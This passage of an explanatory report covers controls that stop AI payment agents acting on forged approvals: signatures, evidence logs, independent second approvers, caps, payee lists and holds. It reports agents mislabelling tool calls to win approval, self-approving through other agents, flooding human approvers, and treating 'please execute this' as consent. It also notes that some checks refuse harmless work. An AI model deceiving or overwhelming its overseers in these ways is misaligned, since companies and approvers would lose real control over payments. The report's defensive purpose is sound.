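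Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the original signature along the whole chain, having each agent sign what it passes on, or using credentials that an intermediary can restrict but not expand. The full set of checks took a median of about 5 milliseconds, so the delay doesn't justify leaving them out.

The experiment was small, with four known participants and invented data. It tested the checking code against prepared attacks, not the judgment of language models. It also doesn't show that the replay protection would work in a live payment system, because the lists of used numbers disappeared whenever the software restarted and the researchers didn't test two copies of the same message arriving at once.

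### Evidence attached to each claim

A signed approval covers one decision by one person. Agents also make claims that a receiver may want to check, such as "the tests passed" or "I fetched this order from the supplier's website." Ghosh's proposal, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), requires an agent to attach evidence from a log it can't write to.

In Ghosh's main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81 and claims that someone called Alice has approved it. All the first agent's tool calls go through a separate signing service, which holds the keys and keeps the log. When Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on that order for one hour, the service records her decision. The agent attaches a copy of the record, with a mathematical proof that it is in the log, and the service signs the message. The receiving agent can then check that $120 is within Alice's limit.

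PCM classifies each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and a claim that rests only on the agent's own report cannot count as proven. This is close to the distinction in Anthropic's constitution between an approval and a report of an approval, but software rather than a model applies it.

The record has to show what Alice decided. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so an agent could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file and get Alice to approve it. A receiver who looked only at the name could then mistake her genuine approval for approval of the refund. PCM therefore checks that the approval covers the action itself.

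Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. PCM accepted 10 of the lies (1.4%), rejected 626, and let the other 76 through with their claims marked as unproven. The marking helps only if the receiving agent doesn't act on unproven claims. Ordinary A2A accepted all 712 lies, and models of six existing protocols, including AP2, accepted between 504 and 712.

The protocol's author produced these results, designed the benchmark and built the models of the competing protocols. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AP2, which secures purchases and was not designed to prove that a software test had passed. The figures show that PCM catches the lies it was built to catch, but they don't measure how many a determined attacker could get past it in a company.

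All 10 accepted lies used stale evidence, meaning records that were true when the signing service logged them but no longer held. In these cases, a software test had passed, then failed after someone changed the code, and the agent cited the earlier pass. An approval can go stale the same way if the director approves a payment in the morning and cancels it at noon. A short expiry time limits the risk, and for a large payment the executor can also check in the payment system whether the director has withdrawn the approval.

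PCM also depends entirely on the signing service, because a criminal who controls it can make false records look as valid as true ones. Ghosh recommends running the service separately from the agents, for example on a different computer.

### What agent frameworks leave to developers

Few of these protections come with the software that developers use to build agents. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reviewed three popular agent frameworks and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. They looked for eight features, such as permissions that trace back to a human, handoffs that can only narrow those permissions, and decisions made outside the model.

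By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had none of the eight features. MCP's authorization rules provide short-lived credentials and partly cover several other features, but don't narrow an agent's permissions when it hands work to another agent.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification of MCP. They also work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents and benefits if customers see a gap, but they cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic with a similar result. That audit covered three toolkits, including one that Dantuluri and Sundi also examined, and found that none rechecked the actual values in a tool call before carrying it out.

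The results mean that a signed approval is just more text for the model to read until a developer makes the payment tool verify it. This isn't a bug in the frameworks, since they don't claim to be authorization systems.

To show that such a check is practical, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. It blocked all four attack scenarios and rejected 200,000 forged or altered credentials. In a simulation with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 of them, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a single broad credential. Like the system Donno and colleagues tested, the broker uses HMACs, but its agents don't get the secret key, so they can't produce valid credentials themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet added the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

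### Stolen keys and deceived principals

A thief who gets the director's private key can sign approvals that pass every check. Storing the key in a secure chip in the director's phone makes it harder to copy, but someone who steals the phone and knows the passcode may still be able to use it. The company needs a quick way to cancel a key, and the payment system has to check for cancellations before it pays.

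Replacing a key creates an opening for pretexting. A fraudster could phone the IT help desk, pose as the director, say the old phone broke and ask to register a new one. This is like planting a new phone number in a supplier's record, and the defence is similar. The help desk can confirm the change through the old device or, if that is gone, by seeing the director in person.

Neither a callback nor a signature helps if a fraudster has persuaded the director to make the payment. In a fake-acquisition scam, AP2's trusted surface would display the payment details accurately, and each later check would confirm that the director had approved exactly that payment.

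Even with signed approvals, someone still has to call the supplier to confirm a new account number before the director signs. If a criminal had changed Harlow Valves' account number before the agent drafted the approval, the director would probably sign it without noticing.

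## Dual authorization and payment limits for AI agents

A company that lets an AI agent enter payments can require a second approval before the money leaves, as it would for a clerk. To keep the process automatic, it can have another agent give that approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud guidance uses financial services as an example, with one agent preparing transactions and another validating them. How much protection the second agent adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first and what evidence it has.

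### Two copies of one model

Suppose a payment agent reads an email, supposedly from the director's assistant, saying that the director has approved a $30,000 payment to a new account. The agent enters the payment. A second agent running on the same model reads the same email and approves it. The bank portal now shows two approvals from two logins, but the second adds hardly any evidence that the director approved the payment, because if one copy of the model accepts an email, the other probably will too.

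Copies of a model don't always agree. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) repeatedly asked 15 models to approve or refuse the same agents' requests, with some randomness in the answers. Every model gave the same answer each time on at least 91% of the items. But when Jing had three models decide whether to allow operations on a computer, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49–71% of the time.

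The second copy isn't a good approver just because it sometimes disagrees with the first at random. It would stop some forgeries by chance, but also some genuine payments, and a fraudster could resubmit a request until both copies accepted it. Jing also cites an industry warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by sending them through one another.

### Shared mistakes across different models

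A company might instead choose a second model from another developer. Several studies have measured how far that makes errors independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

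Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If n models have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent models. Kohli's nine models came from seven families and had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

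Those models are fairly old, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such models each accepted 8% of forged requests, the formula for two approvers implies that about 4.8% would get past both, compared with 0.6% if their errors were unrelated.

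The benefit of changing developers varies between studies. *SynthAVE*, which used models to check product data, found the clearest advantage.

| Study | Average error correlation, same family or developer | Average error correlation, different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models structured their ordinary writing. These differences were a better guide to shared errors than the developers' names. Even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

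Pairing a strong model with a weak one also lowers the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so a company that let one veto payments could expect it to block many genuine ones.

These studies tested models on exam questions and similar tasks, not on forged approvals. Two models may agree more often or less often about a fraudulent email than they did on those tasks. Still, the results give a company no reason to count two models as two independent approvers.

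### What the second approver sees

Giving an approving model better evidence can improve its decisions more than replacing it with a different model. In the experiment by Kodathala and colleagues, 15 approving models were told what the user had asked for and had to spot requests in which an agent was doing something else. They caught 30% of these dishonest requests when they saw only the agent's own description of its action, and 98% when ordinary software showed them the action's actual contents. Every model improved, and the worst model with the accurate display did far better than the best model without it.

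The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the accurate display. Most of these refusals came from placeholder text the researchers had used instead of real documents. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

This experiment leaves out the main difficulty with a relayed approval, because the approving models already had a reliable statement of what the user wanted. In the $30,000 example, the second agent has only the forged email. An accurate display would show $30,000 going to the new account, which matches the email. So a second agent, like a second employee, also needs evidence from outside the request.

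### A model, a person or a separate credential holder

A company can get that evidence from a person or from a separate system that controls the release of payments.

| Second approver | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second model reading the same messages | Fast and cheap | Likely to accept the same forgery |
| A person | Can call the director and may know things that aren't in the messages | Slow, and may approve by habit |
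| A separate credential holder with its own evidence | Doesn't rely on the forged message | Needs reliable records and separate administration |

A second model is still useful as a filter. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, fixed rules allow low-risk actions and block high-risk ones, and a second model examines only those in between. A company could let such a model stop a payment or send it to a person, but not release a payment that would otherwise need a person's approval.

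People may be somewhat more independent of each other than models are. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task. But that estimate assumes the annotators are interchangeable, and the Medidata case shows that one forged email can mislead two officers. A person helps most by calling the director rather than rereading the email.

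Human approvers also have limited time, and Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. None of the seven agent systems that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this limited how many approval requests an agent could send within a run. They built a gateway with such limits, but in simulations, flooding the approver with requests still worked about half the time. Because they modeled the approver, the result shows that limits can be insufficient but doesn't measure how often real employees would give in.

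The separate credential holder can be simple software. For example, a release service could hold the only login that can send money and have no access to email. It would check for the director's signed approval and compare the invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record. Even if the payment agent accepted the forged email as real, it could not produce those records.

A second login adds little if the agent, or one administrator, can reset both logins, so the separation has to extend to administration. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two payment systems with the same number of components. In one, a single party controls the agent, the policy check and the credentials, so that party can make a transfer alone. In the other, a different party controls the final check, including the power to update or restore it.

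Both approvers must also approve the same payment. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a company payment file that needs two approvals, which count only if both refer to the same digest, a short code computed from the file's exact contents.

### The authority cut

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure what an approval rule requires of an attacker. They distinguish who can pass on a message, who can authorize an action, and who can make it happen. In their example, an agent receives a claim that someone has approved a $100 expense, but the official record contradicts it. The agent that delivers the claim may have no right to sign it, and the agent that receives it may be able to request the payment but not make it happen.

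The "authority cut" is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a false approval that satisfies the rule. If Q stands for any set of signers whose signatures are enough, then

authority cut = the size of the smallest Q

If one signature is enough to authorize a payment, an attacker needs to forge only one approval. If two named people must both sign, or any two of three, the attacker needs to forge two. A rule that accepts either the finance director alone or any two managers can be defeated with one forged approval, because the attacker can choose to forge the director's. An emergency override that one person can use also reduces the number to one.

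The number of signatures required doesn't measure how hard the signers are to compromise. Suppose each signer has an independent 10% chance of signing a false approval. If two people must both sign, the false approval succeeds 1% of the time. If any two of three can sign, it succeeds 2.8% of the time because there are three possible pairs instead of one, but the company can still pay when one signer is away.

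The measure rests on four assumptions:

- Different parties control the signing keys, and nobody can forge or share them.
- Honest signers don't sign false claims that lack support.
- Compromised signers can sign false claims in the correct form.
- The software that checks signatures can't look up the truth for itself.

For the check to prevent payments, every route to the payment must also go through it.

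Business email compromise can defeat dual authorization by deceiving the signers. At Medidata, a thief would have had to steal three logins, but the fraudster tricked three honest people into using their own. Requiring several people to approve a payment (a high "authority cut") protects against stolen keys and dishonest insiders, but it protects against deception only if the signers have separate evidence that the request is genuine.

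### How agents responded to signed claims

Zhu and colleagues also tested how GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick respond to such claims. They wrote pairs of artificial tasks that gave the model the same claim, which was true in one version and false in the other. The model could ask for the protected action, such as a payment, take a safer step such as seeking confirmation, or do nothing.

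In one experiment with 24 tasks, Claude requested the action on a false claim 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim came with authenticated identity and delegated authority than when it was unsigned. For Nemotron, the increase was 33 to 38 points. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts, so the models relied more on the claim without getting better at telling true from false. They could not have told the difference, because the true and false versions looked identical to them. Credentials can therefore strongly influence a model even when they provide no evidence about the fact in question.

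A second experiment, with 60 tasks, changed only the information about the source, and the effects were inconsistent. Llama requested the action on 98% of false claims whether or not the source's identity was marked as verified, and Claude never requested it. Marking the identity as verified lowered Nemotron's rate from 50% to zero, but adding irrelevant formatting information raised it to 83%, so it's unclear why Nemotron's rate changed.

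A message's route made little difference when its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons across 120 tasks met the researchers' threshold for a large effect. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, the results varied widely by model.

### What the payment tool blocked

The clearest result came from a tool-side check, which the payment system or another tool runs outside the model before an action takes effect. Zhu and colleagues gave each model 240 false claims with invalid proofs of authorization, drawn from a set of 48 tasks. The tool checked who had signed, whether the signatures covered the action and whether they were still current.

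| Model | Asked for the action | Action went through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column is all zeros because the tool is designed to reject every invalid proof. The zeros show that a company can get the same protection with a gullible model as with a cautious one, provided that no payment can bypass the tool. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the official record, and the model always chose a safe next step.

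The tool could confirm that the right people had signed a claim but not that the claim was true, so a false claim with valid signatures still got through. In a separate experiment with 80 tasks, false claims never got through when too few signers were compromised to satisfy the rule, and always did when enough were.

Only Llama took part in the final version of that experiment. Claude and Nemotron had failed a preliminary test that required certain behavior as well as correctly formatted answers, which could exclude a model for being cautious. The result is therefore a check that the mechanism works and can't be generalized to other models. The researchers also discarded an attempt to test the whole process from message to payment because the agents relaying messages had produced faulty output.

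A stricter signing rule may also stop genuine payments. In another experiment, under the two-of-three rule, Claude asked for the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true, which would leave a person to handle nearly every payment. All of these tasks were artificial and the sets were small, so none of the rates predict how often agents would fail in a real finance department.

### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

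Jing tested a low-effort safeguard by telling three models to get approval before doing anything risky. Together, they allowed 78% of dangerous operations. One treated the words "please execute this" as approval and allowed every dangerous operation.

Jing then moved the decision outside the model. One component proposed actions, another approved or refused them under fixed rules, a third carried them out, and a fourth reviewed the records. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% when the agent could act directly. Much of the improvement came from a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on a computer; without it, the rate was 30.8%. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, which shows that outside controls can block legitimate work. The tests involved commands and files, so the figures don't carry over to payments.

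### Limits that apply whoever gave the order

Some controls restrict every payment an AI agent makes without requiring anyone to decide whether an approval is genuine, so they still work after a forgery has fooled both the agent and its approver. Companies already use all of these controls for employees.

| Control | Familiar form in company payments | What a deceived agent could still do | Main cost |
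|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Limit on an employee's login or card | Lose money up to the cap | Larger payments need a person |
| List of permitted payees | File of approved suppliers | Overpay a listed supplier | New suppliers have to wait |
| Waiting period | Hold before a transfer leaves | Pay a fraudster if nobody checks in time | Later payment |
| Staging | Payment entered but not yet released | Fill the queue with bad payments | Someone or something has to release them |

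Payment limits belong in the payment system. If they exist only in the agent's instructions, a persuasive message may lead the agent to ignore them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which is about blockchain payments, recommends putting spending caps, approved payees and time windows as close to the wallet as possible.

### Spending caps

A cap on each payment, like an approval threshold, also needs a limit on the total. *Provable Compliance* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month on approved cloud services. The system reserves part of the monthly allowance before each payment so that two simultaneous payments can't use the same money.

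Under a daily payment cap, a company can lose at most the cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices the fraud. With a cap of $10,000, a company that checks its accounts every working day can lose $10,000, and one that checks every fifth working day can lose $50,000. One of the companies the SEC investigated sent fraudsters 14 transfers over several weeks, so a cap without regular checks could still allow a large loss.

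Payment limits also need a rule for counting failed payments. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules for agents, counts every attempt it allows, even if the outcome is unknown. This is safer because a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through. However, a few technical faults can use up the allowance and block genuine payments.

Payment caps suit small, frequent purchases better than supplier invoices. Under a $5,000 cap, a $48,000 payment to a supplier such as Harlow Valves would always need a person's approval. If the company raised the cap to $50,000 to avoid that, one forged approval could cost it almost that much.

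### Lists of permitted payees

A payee list addresses BEC more directly, because the fraudster usually needs the money to go to a new account. In the $30,000 example, the payment system would refuse the transfer however convincing the email was. The list has to contain account numbers as well as names, or the fraudster could pair a real supplier's name with their own account.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that lets a user approve similar payments in advance. The approval can allow the amount to vary up to a limit, but it must specify the recipient and the account. This lets an agent pay a monthly bill that varies without letting it choose who gets the money.

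The fraudster's remaining option is to get onto the payee list. If the agent can add payees, a forged notice of new bank details defeats the control. A person should therefore make each change after a callback to the supplier. The check takes time, but the company does it once per account instead of once per invoice. In the earlier example, where three of 60 daily invoices needed the director's approval, the agent could still pay the other 57 automatically.

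### Waiting periods

Agents can pay so quickly that people have less time to notice a fraud, and delaying payments restores some of that time. A hold of two or three days might have saved the money at Medidata, which discovered its fraud two days after the first transfer, and at Principle Solutions, where the controller spoke to the real managing director the next day. It would probably have been too short for Arup, whose employee contacted headquarters only after about a week.

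These comparisons assume that a hold would not have changed anyone's behavior, but fraudsters could use the time to apply more pressure or, as at Principle Solutions, to answer the bank's question. A hold works better if it ends only when the director confirms the payment in a callback, not automatically when nobody objects.

A two-day wait usually costs nothing when an invoice is due in 30 days. But it can make a company miss a discount for prompt payment, or delay goods that the supplier won't ship until the money arrives. A company can limit these problems by applying the hold only to the first payment to a new account and to unusually large amounts.

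### Staging a payment before release

Staging means that an agent can prepare an action but not complete it. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent that prepares a letter can't deliver it. In a bank portal, the equivalent is an agent that can enter payments but not release them. Until the release, the company can easily correct or delete an entry. A completed wire transfer is much harder to recover, so a system that relies on undoing an agent's mistakes has to catch a bad payment before it is released.

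Developers can test this boundary automatically. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends checking that the software stops before an action has any effect, and that it behaves correctly after either an approval or a refusal. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, requires the system to hold ambiguous payments until someone reconciles them, and to block new ones if a required control or the record of actions is unavailable. Under these rules, a technical fault can stop all payments, including urgent ones, until someone repairs it.

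Having the agent stage payments for a person to release saves less work than full automation, but the agent can still collect the invoices, enter the details and flag discrepancies. The person could then release routine payments to listed suppliers as a batch and examine new accounts one by one. If the person releases everything at once without checking the new accounts, staging only delays a fraudulent payment until the batch goes out.
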